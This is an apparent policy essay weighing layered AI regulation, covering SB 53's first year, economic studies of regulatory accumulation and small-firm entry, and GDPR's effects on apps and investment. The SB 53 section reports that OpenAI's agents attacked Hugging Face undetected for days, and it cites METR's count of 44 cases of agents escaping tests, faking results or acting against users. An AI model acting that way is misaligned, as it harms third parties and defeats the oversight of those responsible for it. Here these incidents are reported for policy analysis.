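Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, is the best-known critic of redundancy. His 1993 book *The Limits of Safety* examines near-accidents with US nuclear weapons. His 2004 article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* describes three ways that adding guards to a nuclear site might make it less secure.

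Extra safeguards make a system more complex and can themselves cause accidents. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal that designers had added for safety broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Similarly, an AI auditor's copy of a model's weights could give thieves a second place to steal them from. Staff trying to contain a runaway model may also have to stop and write reports for four authorities.

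People also work less hard when they believe someone else is checking. California might assume the EU's AI Office has examined a model closely, while the AI Office assumes the auditors have. Suppose adding a third checker makes all three less careful, so each misses 40% of failures instead of 20%. Together they would miss 6.4%, more than the 4% that two careful checkers would miss.

Finally, safeguards can encourage risk-taking. A company that has passed an audit may release its next model sooner or give it more freedom. Governor Newsom raised a related concern when he vetoed SB 1047, California's earlier AI safety bill, in 2024. He objected that rules for only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

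Sagan's mechanisms are real, but they don't apply equally to every rule. He studied weapons and reactors, in which a fault in one part can spread to others within seconds. Two disclosure laws have no such physical connection, so a mistake on New York's form cannot make California's form fail. The argument applies better to safeguards that involve the model itself, such as auditors' access to weights. Sloppiness also has to be severe to cancel the benefit of an added layer. In the example above, the third check helps until each check's miss rate rises above about 34%. Lawmakers can reduce the danger by giving each authority its own question to answer and naming which authority must act first. It is harder to design rules that prevent risk-taking, and impressionistic evidence from other industries is a weak guide to how AI companies respond to passing an audit.

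### Regulatory debt

Another objection is about the quality of the layers. Ramzanali and Lenhart use the term "regulatory debt" for what builds up when a government handles a new technology through laws written for other purposes and industries. They compare it to hastily written code, which the programmer Ward Cunningham likened to a loan in 1992. One of their examples is the June 2026 export-control directive on Anthropic's models, which the government lifted within weeks after informal negotiations. This kind of regulation is quick, but companies can't easily predict it and the public can't easily see how officials reached their decision.

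Ramzanali and Lenhart also object that laws for a few frontier companies ignore the markets around them, including data brokers, cloud computing, search engines and app stores. All the frontier laws share this gap, so adding more laws on the same template would not narrow it.

The objection is stronger against some rules than others. Export controls on a chatbot fit the definition of regulatory debt well, but SB 53 and the laws modeled on it do not, because legislators wrote them for frontier AI. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that such laws "may be necessary today". Waiting for a better statute also has a downside, because Congress has not yet passed one and a flawed check still catches some problems. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right place to start.

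*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, defends the law as a way to learn. Developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, officials check the claims, and legislators use the findings to write better rules. On this view, an early law is more like an experiment than a debt. That works only if officials do check the claims and legislators return to the subject. Otherwise the stopgap becomes permanent, as Ramzanali and Lenhart fear.

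Their remedy, one expert agency, would end many of the contradictions between rules. It would also put more of the checks under one leadership and one budget, the kind of dependence Landau warned against. A single agency can be combined with layered checks. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA, the industry body that polices US stockbrokers. Several AI executives praised FINRA as a model in 2026. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that it works only because of the agency and the securities laws behind it, and they quote the advocacy group Better Markets, which found "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that backing.

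### What SB 53's first year shows

SB 53 had been in force for eleven months by early December 2026. There is little public evidence of its effects, partly because incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk go to the state rather than the public. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

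The published frameworks let outsiders check whether companies keep their commitments. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, explains that OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, and that the group said this rating required extra safeguards against misbehavior by the model. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed the model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for this kind of autonomy.

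Before 2026 this would have been a dispute over a voluntary promise, but SB 53 made it an allegation of lawbreaking, with possible fines. The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. The episode also shows how much the check depends on the developer, which writes the promise, interprets it and runs the tests that determine whether it applies.

The attack on Hugging Face was a harder test, and SB 53's reporting duty played no part in exposing it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the sequence:

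- From July 8 to 13, OpenAI's agents carried out the main part of the attack.
- On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed the breach. It had detected the intrusion and stopped it without help from OpenAI, as KQED reports.
- On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data.
- On July 19, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert.
- On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

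The victim noticed the incident before the developer did. A duty to report within 15 days, or even 72 hours, cannot help until the developer knows that something has happened. But OpenAI later acknowledged that some earlier signals could have prompted a faster response, so part of the failure was that the company was slow to act on information it already had.

Even once OpenAI knew, California law did not require a report. A state emergency official, Jonathan Snow, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody was hurt, and KQED notes that the law excludes this kind of safety evaluation. A stricter official might have read the law differently, because its clause on models that deceive their developer exempts only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI's test measured hacking. The emergency office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require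 reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Other layers covered some of the gap. The attack was reportable under the EU AI Act, and OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office, according to Bastians and Herbosch (2026) in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. One law clearly covered what another missed, although Bastians and Herbosch warn that future incidents may fall outside the EU's rules as well. Older laws also helped. A coalition of state attorneys general told OpenAI that it may have violated consumer protection and privacy statutes, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Ramzanali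 and Lenhart would call such general-purpose statutes patches, but here they gave officials a way to demand answers, though only after the attack.

The most detailed outside account came from METR and another research group, Redwood Research, both invited by OpenAI. Mission Local reports that OpenAI restricted their work to 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregular behavior as early as May. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it responded. Because auditors visit once a year, a mandatory audit might not have caught a five-day attack, but it could have found beforehand that the monitoring was inadequate. The developer would also have had less control over the auditors' questions.

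It is harder to tell whether SB 53 has changed what labs do. OpenAI has expanded its monitoring since July. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company also paused some internal work on a new model, Astra, which had reached a critical threshold for hacking ability. The law requires developers to keep to such thresholds, but OpenAI had them before SB 53 existed, and the attack gave it a strong reason to be careful anyway. But KQED cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger levels. SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its framework but allows it to rewrite the framework first.

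The law's private reporting channels may have had more effect than outsiders can see. This is most likely for the regular summaries of risk from internal use, since they cover models the public never uses. But Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found little guidance on what such disclosures should contain, so even the officials who read them may struggle to compare labs.

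The clearest effect so far has been on the debate about the law. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026 it asked California to extend the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, a change that Quiroz-Gutierrez notes could also burden its competitors. In November the state published recommendations, which the governor's office summarized in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They include state baseline standards, wider incident reporting, independent testing at every stage of development and a power to order emergency shutdowns. None of these proposals is law yet. The incidents that prompted them became public mainly through the victim, the companies' announcements and the press. METR has now documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers escaped tests, faked results or acted against their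 users' intentions.

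## Accumulated regulation and the entry of new firms

Any assessment of additional rules should weigh the safety they provide against the businesses they keep from starting. Most AI laws are too new to show such losses clearly, but economists have looked for similar losses across the US economy, where federal rules have accumulated for decades. Their work bears on the first two premises of the critics' argument, that obligations add up to a large combined cost and that this cost falls most heavily on small and new firms. Most of these economists used the same database, RegData, but they reached different conclusions.

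### How RegData measures regulation

Researchers used to measure the amount of regulation by counting pages or comparing file sizes. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University that generally favors less regulation, built RegData as a finer measure. Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, explain how it works:

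1. A program reads the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains all federal regulations in force. In each part, it counts words and phrases that usually signal an obligation: "shall", "must", "may not", "required" and "prohibited".
2. Another program estimates the probability that each part concerns a given industry. Its developers trained it on official descriptions of industries and on notices in which regulators had named the industries a rule would affect.
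3. For each industry and year, RegData multiplies the word counts by the probabilities and adds up the results.

For example, a part of the code that contains 200 such words and has a 60% chance of concerning airlines adds 120 to the airlines' total. Early versions of RegData matched rules to industries with search terms instead of a trained program, and results can change from one version to the next.

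The index passes some basic checks. It is more than ten times as high for waste management as for couriers. It jumped for banking after Congress tightened financial regulation in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and it tends to be somewhat higher in industries that employ more lawyers.

But a word count doesn't measure stringency. Requiring a factory to post a notice counts as much as requiring it to install a million-dollar filter. A word count doesn't measure enforcement either. Beata Javorcik, an Oxford economist who commented on Goldschlag and Tabarrok's paper, suggested that lobbyists may ensure that some rules lack effective enforcement. RegData also leaves out a rule's benefits, such as preventing accidents, and any exemptions for small businesses. It counts a rule that opens a market to new companies as a burden like any other.

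*Regulatory Accumulation, Business Dynamism and Economic Growth in Canada* (2025), a study from the national statistics agency, shows that the number of rules can grow while their stringency falls. Federal requirements grew by 37% from 2006 to 2021, according to a count similar to RegData developed by the accounting firm KPMG and the Canadian transport ministry. Yet an OECD index of how strictly rules limit competition in Canadian energy, transport and telecommunications fell by 13% between 2006 and 2018. Canadian airlines, for example, must follow more rules on safety and customer service than before, but new domestic carriers can now enter a market that used to be closed to them.

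RegData's main database also covers only federal rules. Gutiérrez and Philippon (2019), in *The Failure of Free Entry*, point out that the share of US workers who need a license for their job grew from under 5% in the 1950s to over 25% in 2008, largely because of state requirements. This gap is serious for AI because California's SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois would not add to the federal count.

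### Fewer new firms, or no effect?

Bailey and Thomas compared 215 US industries from 1998 to 2011 in *Regulating Away Competition* (2015, published in a journal in 2017). They controlled for permanent differences between industries and for events, such as recessions, that affect all industries in the same year. In effect, they tested whether an industry had fewer new firms than usual when its regulation had grown faster than other industries'.

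Bailey and Thomas found that a 10% increase in regulation was associated with 0.5% fewer firm births and 0.9% less hiring. Federal regulation grew by 24% over the period they studied, so by their estimate it reduced firm births by 1.2%, or about 30 firms a year in the average industry. Regulation did not drive more firms out of business, and closures among large firms fell slightly. They infer that established companies benefit from rules that keep newcomers out.

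Their evidence that small firms suffer more than large ones is weaker than it looks. With 10% more regulation, births fell by about 0.4% among small firms and 0.6% among large ones. Only the small-firm result is statistically significant, but that is because the large-firm estimate is much less precise, and it doesn't show a bigger effect on small firms. The census data also record new workplaces, so a supermarket chain's new branch counts as a birth.

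Goldschlag and Tabarrok studied 75 broader industries from 1999 to 2013 and used a different outcome, the startup rate, which is the number of new workplaces as a percentage of existing ones. This rate fell from 13.7% in 1980 to 11.7% just before the 2008 recession, and both authors had expected regulation to play a large role in the decline. They found no significant link between regulation and startups, even when they allowed for delays of up to two years or used the yearly change in regulation instead of its level. Most of the significant links they did find were between more regulation and more job creation. The startup rate had fallen in both lightly and heavily regulated industries.

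The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The average startup rate in Goldschlag and Tabarrok's data was 10.6%, so Bailey and Thomas's estimate implies that 10% more regulation would lower that rate by about 0.05 percentage points. The margin of error on Goldschlag and Tabarrok's main estimate runs from a fall of 0.13 points to a rise of 0.26, so their data cannot rule out the effect Bailey and Thomas found.

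An effect of that size also could not explain the national decline, because regulation would have had to grow more than twentyfold to lower the startup rate from 13.7% to 11.7% on its own. Regulation may well deter some founders without being the main reason Americans start fewer businesses.

Chambers, McLaughlin and Sherouse (2020), in *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Dynamism*, tried to reconcile the two papers by running both analyses on the same five datasets. They concluded that the choice of outcome explains the disagreement. For example, if new firms add 4% a year in one industry and 10% in another, and new rules deter a fifth of founders in both, the startup rate falls by 0.8 percentage points in the first and 2 in the second. Bailey and Thomas would detect this effect because they test for an equal percentage drop in births, whereas Goldschlag and Tabarrok might miss it because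 they test for an equal drop in percentage points.

This explanation is sensible, but the replication only partly supported Bailey and Thomas's findings. Four of the five estimates for firm births were negative and two were statistically significant, one of them only by a lenient standard. The estimates ranged from 4.3% fewer births to 0.5% more for a 10% increase in regulation. The link with hiring was more consistent and was significant in four of the five datasets.

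The 2020 paper then proposes a new model in which the effect of regulation depends on how many startups an industry had before. This model gave a negative effect in every version, and Chambers and colleagues connect most of the recent decline in dynamism to regulation. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the estimate they set out to defend, in which 13 years of growing regulation reduced births by 1.2%. Their results also vary widely with the version of RegData used, with 10% more regulation lowering the startup rate by between 0.4% and 2% of its level in the first year.

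Several of these authors have ties to the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. Mercatus published Bailey and Thomas's working paper, although both authors taught at Creighton University. Patrick McLaughlin, who helped create RegData, directed research at Mercatus when he co-wrote the 2020 paper and an earlier one with Chambers, an affiliated scholar there. These ties are a reason to check the analysis, as with research that industry pays for. But the best-known null result also comes partly from George Mason, where Tabarrok teaches, and it contradicted his expectations.

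### Small firms, large firms and lobbying

The earlier paper, *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size* (Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards, 2018), counted existing firms instead of new ones, from 1998 to 2015. When restrictions on an industry grew by 10%, the number of small firms fell by about 0.5%, while the number of firms with 500 or more employees did not detectably change. If every industry had received 10% more restrictions in 2015, there would have been almost 21,000 fewer firms with under five employees, out of 3.6 million.

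Some of these firms may have grown rather than closed, since a firm leaves the smallest category when it hires a fifth employee. The timing also raises doubt, because almost the whole effect appears from 2008 onward, when the financial crisis and slow recovery hurt small firms while federal agencies were writing many new rules. Before then, 10% more restrictions were associated with 0.15% fewer of the smallest firms, compared with 0.85% fewer afterward.

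Gutiérrez and Philippon compared small and large firms within the same industry, which is a better comparison because anything that affects both equally cancels out. On average, regulation had no significant effect on the growth in the number of firms, but the effect differed by firm size. They estimated that a doubling of regulation slowed the yearly growth in the number of small firms by about 2.5 percentage points relative to large ones. The gap was widest for firms with 10 to 19 employees and narrowed as firms got bigger.

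Part of the gap could come from a gain for large firms, because the estimate for them alone is positive, though very imprecise. The main comparison also leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, and many AI start-ups begin smaller than that.

Gutiérrez and Philippon believe that lobbying is part of the reason. Until the late 1990s, new firms tended to enter the industries in which investors valued companies most highly relative to their assets. That link has since disappeared, and they found that regulation explained the change better than technology did. They also measured how established firms' profit margins changed just after their industry received an unusually large number of new restrictions. Margins barely changed in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, but in the most recent decade of the data they rose by about 4 percentage points, from an average of around 13%.

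Lobbying spending was associated with slower growth among small firms. The combination of heavy lobbying and heavy regulation appeared to hurt them more, although this second result is statistically weaker. These findings fit the theory that big companies shape rules to suit themselves. If so, small firms are harmed partly by who shapes the rules, not only by how many there are. Large AI companies have lobbied both for and against regulation, as OpenAI did over SB 53. These findings don't show whether a market with fewer, larger AI developers would be more dangerous.

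None of these papers measures what firms spend on compliance. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) measured this in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*. They rated 19,636 job tasks by how closely each relates to regulation and combined the ratings with wage data from about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014. The average firm spent between 1.34% and 3.33% of its wage bill on regulatory work, depending on how broadly they defined it. The upper figure includes tax compliance.

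Compliance costs were highest relative to wages at firms with around 500 employees, where the ratio was 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. Trebbi and colleagues suggest that the burden initially grows with firm size because many rules exempt small firms or treat them more leniently. Beyond about 500 employees, firms can hire compliance specialists and spread the cost over more staff. They found no sign that weaker enforcement against small firms explains the pattern.

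An older estimate for the National Association of Manufacturers, which Chambers and colleagues (2018) cite, suggests the opposite. It put the cost of federal regulation at $11,724 per employee in firms with fewer than 50 workers and $9,083 in firms with 100 or more. The wage data are more reliable because they record what firms pay people to do. But they cover only existing firms and leave out the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system, which matters most to a founder deciding whether to start. They also exclude fees for outside lawyers, on whom a firm with five employees is likely to depend.

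The Canadian study covers all incorporated businesses with at least one employee. It reports that the growth of regulation from 2006 to 2021 lowered the yearly rate at which new firms enter by about 1 percentage point, or 10%, but that figure was rounded up twice. The unrounded estimate is 0.6 points, or about 7% of the average entry rate. Regulation slowed output and employment growth about 20% less in firms with fewer than 100 employees than in larger ones, perhaps because large firms run more lines of business and so come under more rules. But it reduced investment per worker about 20% more in the small firms.

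These results only partly support the second premise. Growing regulation probably limits the number of small firms in the United States, but small firms don't always bear the heaviest cost, and exemptions seem to be one reason.

For AI, this makes the design of thresholds important. Under the California model, the burden relative to size may be heaviest for a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue, because it takes on the duties of a large developer without a compliance department like Google's. A start-up with $5 million in revenue doesn't face this problem in California, though it could in the EU.

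### Does regulation cause the losses?

All these studies use observational data, and regulation is not assigned to industries at random. Javorcik notes that regulators may turn to fast-growing industries that they had previously ignored. Regulation would then appear alongside many new firms, which would hide any harm from the regulation. The studies could just as well overstate the harm. If an industry has a crisis, small firms may fail and lawmakers may write new rules, and the rules would then seem to have caused the failures. Andreas Madestam, a Stockholm University economist who also commented on Goldschlag and Tabarrok's paper, gives the example of new technology, which can make production complex enough to need more rules while also replacing workers.

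Bailey and Thomas found that changes in regulation helped predict firm births a year later, but firm births did not help predict later regulation. This makes it less likely that a lack of new firms leads to more rules. But something else could still affect both, such as a scandal that regulators respond to within months and founders respond to within a year or two.

Goldschlag and Tabarrok tried to isolate rules that an industry could not have caused. They separated general regulations, such as those on the minimum wage, from rules aimed at a single industry, and found that neither kind reduced dynamism. They also found that more regulation of an industry's suppliers was associated with more start-ups in that industry. Strict rules for chemical plants seem unlikely to lead people to found companies that buy chemicals, so the method may still be picking up unrelated trends.

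Gutiérrez and Philippon's comparison within industries deals with many of these problems, including general growth or decline, but not fully with changes that favor large firms. If online sales help big retailers and also prompt new consumer protection rules, small shops will lose ground as regulation grows, even if the rules cost them nothing. Gutiérrez and Philippon adjust for the advantages of size, but only with rough estimates for broad sectors. They also use changes in established firms' cash flow to predict how much an industry would lobby for reasons unrelated to regulation, but concede that cash flow is not a truly independent cause.

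Madestam proposed a cleaner test that compares finance with other industries before and after the Dodd-Frank Act. Dodd-Frank and GDPR, the EU's privacy law, came suddenly and affected some firms much more than others, which makes it easier to separate the effect of rules from slow trends.

Even a reliable causal estimate would provide only part of the evidence needed for the displacement argument. These datasets record firms, jobs and wages, but they don't track people who decide not to start a company, who might instead join a large competitor, move abroad or become teachers. The studies may therefore help to estimate the displaced share, d, but not the replacement rate, m.

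Applying their percentages to AI is also risky because they come from industries in which regulation usually grows by a few percent a year. A developer with almost no AI-specific duties in 2024 may have dozens by 2028, a far larger proportional increase than most in the data. Bailey and Thomas's estimate implies that tripling restrictions would reduce firm births by only about 5%, but no one has checked whether the estimate holds for an increase that large.

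### Does a rule cost more because others already exist?

The strong claim about accumulation is that rules interact, so that two rules that would each cost a firm $10,000 alone cost it more than $20,000 together. None of these studies establishes this. Most show only that more rules go with fewer or slower-growing firms, which would also happen if each rule had a fixed cost and the costs added up. To test the claim, researchers would have to see whether the same new rule harms firms more where many rules already apply than where few do.

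| Result | More rules, fewer or weaker firms? | Does each rule cost more because of the others? |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey and Thomas: 0.5% fewer births for 10% more regulation | Yes | Not tested |
| Bailey and Thomas: the number of different regulators makes no difference | Not the question | Some evidence against |
| Goldschlag and Tabarrok: no significant link with start-ups | No | Not tested |
| Chambers and colleagues (2018): a larger loss of small firms after two years of fast regulatory growth | Yes | Some evidence for, with other explanations |
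| Gutiérrez and Philippon: small firms lose ground to large ones | Yes, for small firms | Tested for lobbying, not for other rules |
| Trebbi and colleagues: compliance takes 1.34% to 3.33% of wages | Not the question | Not tested |
| The Canadian study: lower entry and investment | Yes | Not tested |

Most of the equations could not have detected interaction anyway, because they relate a percentage change in regulation to a change in the number of firms. For an industry with 10 rules, an eleventh is a 10% increase, and Bailey and Thomas's equation predicts 0.5% fewer firm births. For an industry with 100 rules, one more is a 1% increase, and the equation predicts 0.05% fewer. The method assumes that each additional rule matters less as the stock grows, which is the reverse of the strong claim. The Canadian study argues that a rule that looks beneficial alone may do harm when added to others,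 but its equation has the same form and doesn't test the idea.

The best evidence for compounding comes from the 2018 paper by Chambers and colleagues. In industries whose regulation had grown faster than average, by more than 3.83% a year, in each of the two previous years, 10% more restrictions went with 1.54% fewer of the smallest firms and 1% fewer firms with under 500 employees, compared with about 0.5% normally. The Mercatus Center's *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size*, a web summary of the paper, presents this as proof that accumulation "has a compounding effect".

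That claim is too strong because the test measures how fast rules have recently arrived, not how many are in force. A firm still training staff for last year's rules may struggle with this year's, but the difficulty could pass once it catches up. The test would not count an industry with a huge but stable rulebook as heavily burdened.

The timing is again a problem because, averaged across industries, the only run of fast regulatory growth in the period was from 2010 to 2012, when small firms were still recovering from the recession. Bailey and Thomas accounted for such nationwide shocks with a separate adjustment for each year. The 2018 paper uses only national unemployment and output, on the grounds that yearly adjustments would overlap too closely with those two measures. Dropping the two measures and keeping the yearly adjustments would have avoided the overlap. The results for jobs are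 also inconsistent. After a run of fast regulatory growth, new restrictions were associated with larger job losses at the smallest firms and at firms with 500 or more employees, but not across small firms as a whole.

Bailey and Thomas ran the test closest to the situation of AI developers, who answer to several authorities at once. They counted the federal regulators overseeing each industry and found that the number had no effect on firm births, closures or hiring. If overlap between authorities made each rule more expensive to follow, industries with more regulators should have done worse. But they mention this result only in passing and do not report the estimates, so readers cannot tell whether the effect is close to zero or just hard to measure.

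A rough comparison also counts against compounding. Trebbi and colleagues found that US firms' total compliance costs grew by about 1% a year after inflation from 2002 to 2014. In the data Bailey and Thomas used, federal regulation grew by about 1.7% a year from 1998 to 2011. If each new rule had cost more than the last, costs should have grown faster than the number of rules, but they seem to have grown more slowly. This is weak evidence because the periods only partly overlap and the cost estimates, which are based on wages, leave out projects that firms gave up.

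Chambers and colleagues recount legal scholars' theoretical arguments about whether regulations together cost more or less than the sum of their individual costs. Jonathan Adler, writing for the Cato Institute in 1993, compared regulations to "straws that eventually break the camel's back". Steven Bradford argued in 2004 that the total can be lower than the sum because duties overlap. For example, if one law requires a company to train its recruiters not to discriminate against disabled people, and another requires similar training about women and minorities, one course can cover both.

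Bradford's reasoning fits the state AI laws where they repeat one another, as they do on safety frameworks. Adler's fits better where a new law requires different work, such as the Illinois audit, and that work falls to the few safety engineers already busy with the EU's tests.

Adler's image can also apply when costs only add up, so critics of accumulated rules do not need to show that costs compound. Suppose a founder expects a yearly profit of $100,000 and each rule costs $30,000 a year. After three rules the business would still earn $10,000, but a fourth would make it unprofitable and stop the founder, even though it costs no more than the first. The number of start-ups a new rule deters therefore depends on how many were already close to breaking even. Bailey and Thomas found that closures did not increase, which suggests that this seldom happens to existing firms, which have already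 paid their start-up costs. Founders can still decide not to start, and a government agency that assessed the fourth rule separately would record a cost of $30,000 but miss the loss of the firm.

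## What privacy law and early AI compliance costs show

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on May 25, 2018. Because it was a sudden change, it allows a cleaner test than RegData does. It requires companies to have consent or another legal ground for using personal data, to protect the data, and to let people see, correct and delete it. It covers any company that handles EU residents' data, wherever the company is based. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

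This wide reach also makes GDPR hard to study. Ideally, economists would compare firms under the law with similar firms outside it, but few online businesses are clearly outside it.

### Apps that left and apps that never appeared

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The number available peaked at 2.8 million in late 2017 and fell by about a third within a year. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when GDPR took effect. The number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%.

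The apps that left had only about 3.3% of total usage, so counting exits overstates their importance. The displaced share, d, would be about a third by number of apps and about 3% by usage.

The missing new apps are a bigger loss. Developers can't easily predict which apps will succeed, so a drop in launches removes future successes as well as failures. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%. Janßen and colleagues use a model to estimate that consumers' benefit from apps would eventually fall by 32%, assuming that launches stay low and that the lost apps would have been as good, on average, as the rest.

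A response from the University of Oxford (2022) attributes most of the exits to Google instead. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to support recent versions of Android, and in 2018 it began the first big clean-up of outdated apps in the Play Store's ten-year history. The store lost 116,654 apps in one day, more than a month before GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and the number of apps in its store fell only gradually in 2018.

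Janßen and colleagues judged that Google's policies came too early or too late to explain the exits. They also found that apps requesting sensitive information, such as a user's location, were almost twice as likely as other apps to leave within a quarter. But their other evidence fits a clean-up at least as well. The apps that left had received few updates, and they disappeared from stores outside the EU too. Developers in six non-EU countries lost about as large a share of their apps as European developers did.

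The result for new apps is more convincing, because launches on Apple's store also fell by about half between mid-2017 and late 2018. Google's clean-up can't explain that drop, although a maturing market might explain part of it. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app. The survey missed developers who had already quit.

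Users gained some privacy in return. The share of new apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission fell from about 50% to 44%, though some of this decline continued an earlier trend.

### Web vendors and concentration

Websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors and host videos. These vendors often receive visitors' personal data, so a website can reduce its legal risk by using fewer of them. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) used software that posed as a user in France to visit more than 27,000 popular sites repeatedly during 2018. The software recorded which vendors each site contacted.

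One week after GDPR took effect, sites had 15% fewer links to vendors. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration among vendors rose by 17%, with most of the rise coming from Google and Facebook. Three-quarters of the drop in links came within two days of the deadline, which makes other causes unlikely.

By the end of 2018, overall vendor use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels. In advertising, however, vendor use was still 6% lower and concentration was still 6.3% higher, after initially rising 25.3%.

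The recovery does not prove that the law's effect on competition was harmless or brief. Vendor use had been growing for years, so even after returning to its old level, it could still have been lower than it would have been without GDPR. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and many sites kept loading tracking software before visitors agreed to it. Some of the recovery may have come from sites that stopped trying to comply. The effect lasted longest in advertising, the category that regulators criticized most, so a law with stricter enforcement might increase concentration for longer.

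Sites with a small share of EU visitors cut more vendors than sites with many EU visitors or none. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because a site's potential fine is based on all its revenue, even if only 2% of its audience is in Europe. The EU AI Act's maximum fines also depend on worldwide turnover, so foreign developers with few European customers may have the strongest reason to avoid the EU market.

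### Venture investment

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, has a better comparison group. It compares venture deals in the EU with deals in the United States and elsewhere before and after GDPR, and European start-ups are more likely than American ones to depend on European users' data. INFORMS, the journal's publisher, reports the main numbers in *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). Monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States. The relative fall was 31% for ventures that rely more on data and 34% for early-stage deals. The data end in April 2019, and the effects were already smaller in the second six months than in the first.

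Measuring Europe's deals relative to America's can exaggerate Europe's loss if money moves from Europe to America. If each starts with 100 deals and ten move, Europe has 90 and America has 110. That is a relative fall of 18%, although Europe has lost only 10% of its deals. The relative figure also captures displacement, since the ten deals that moved still happen, but under a different law.

*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) compared industries that use a lot of personal data with industries that use less, in both Europe and the United States, before and after GDPR. This comparison controls for any general shift away from European start-ups. In the data-heavy European industries, funding rounds with US investors and no EU investors fell by 19.2% relative to the comparison groups.

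These are the strongest GDPR results on small and new firms. They support the second premise of the displacement argument, that costs fall hardest on such firms, and they suggest some investors move away from regulated markets. They do not show that the start-ups that got funded were more dangerous or less scrutinized, so they provide little evidence about m, the replacement rate.

### Rules for everyone and rules for a few

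GDPR applies to both Google and a student with one free app. A €3,000 legal bill is enough to end an app that earns €1,000 a year, and a huge number of apps on the Play Store had hardly any income. A law whose main duties apply only above $500 million in revenue would not create that expense for the student. A universal rule therefore removes many tiny businesses that a high threshold would exempt.

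GDPR also made it harder to target advertisements using personal data, and advertising provided over two-thirds of app revenue. In the German survey, 38% of developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue. Publishing a safety framework takes staff time but does not remove a source of income. For both reasons, California's SB 53 and similar state laws will probably drive away fewer developers than GDPR's effects suggest.

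It is a better guide to the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses. These rules depend on what a system does, not on how much computing power or revenue its maker has. A five-person company that ranks job applicants can fall under them, although the Act simplifies some of the paperwork for small firms.

### The dispute over the EU's estimates

The most widely repeated cost figures for AI regulation concern these high-risk systems. Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. He wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, an ITIF-affiliated think tank that opposed the proposal.

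The research institute CEPS, which had helped produce the official cost study, objected that Mueller had misused its numbers. According to CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), he probably applied its highest estimate of compliance cost, 17%, to all AI investment. That estimate covered only high-risk systems at companies that had not yet met any of the requirements. CEPS assumed that 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, and the European Commission expected between 5% and 15%.

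This assumption greatly affects the total. If €31 billion is 17% of investment, total investment is about €182 billion. If a tenth of that is in high-risk systems, the cost falls to €3.1 billion. If companies would have done half the required work anyway (an illustrative assumption), it falls to about €1.6 billion. Mueller argued that 35% of the economy by value was in high-risk sectors, which would give €10.9 billion, but the Act covers only particular uses within those sectors. In education, for example, it covers software that grades students, not every program a school buys.

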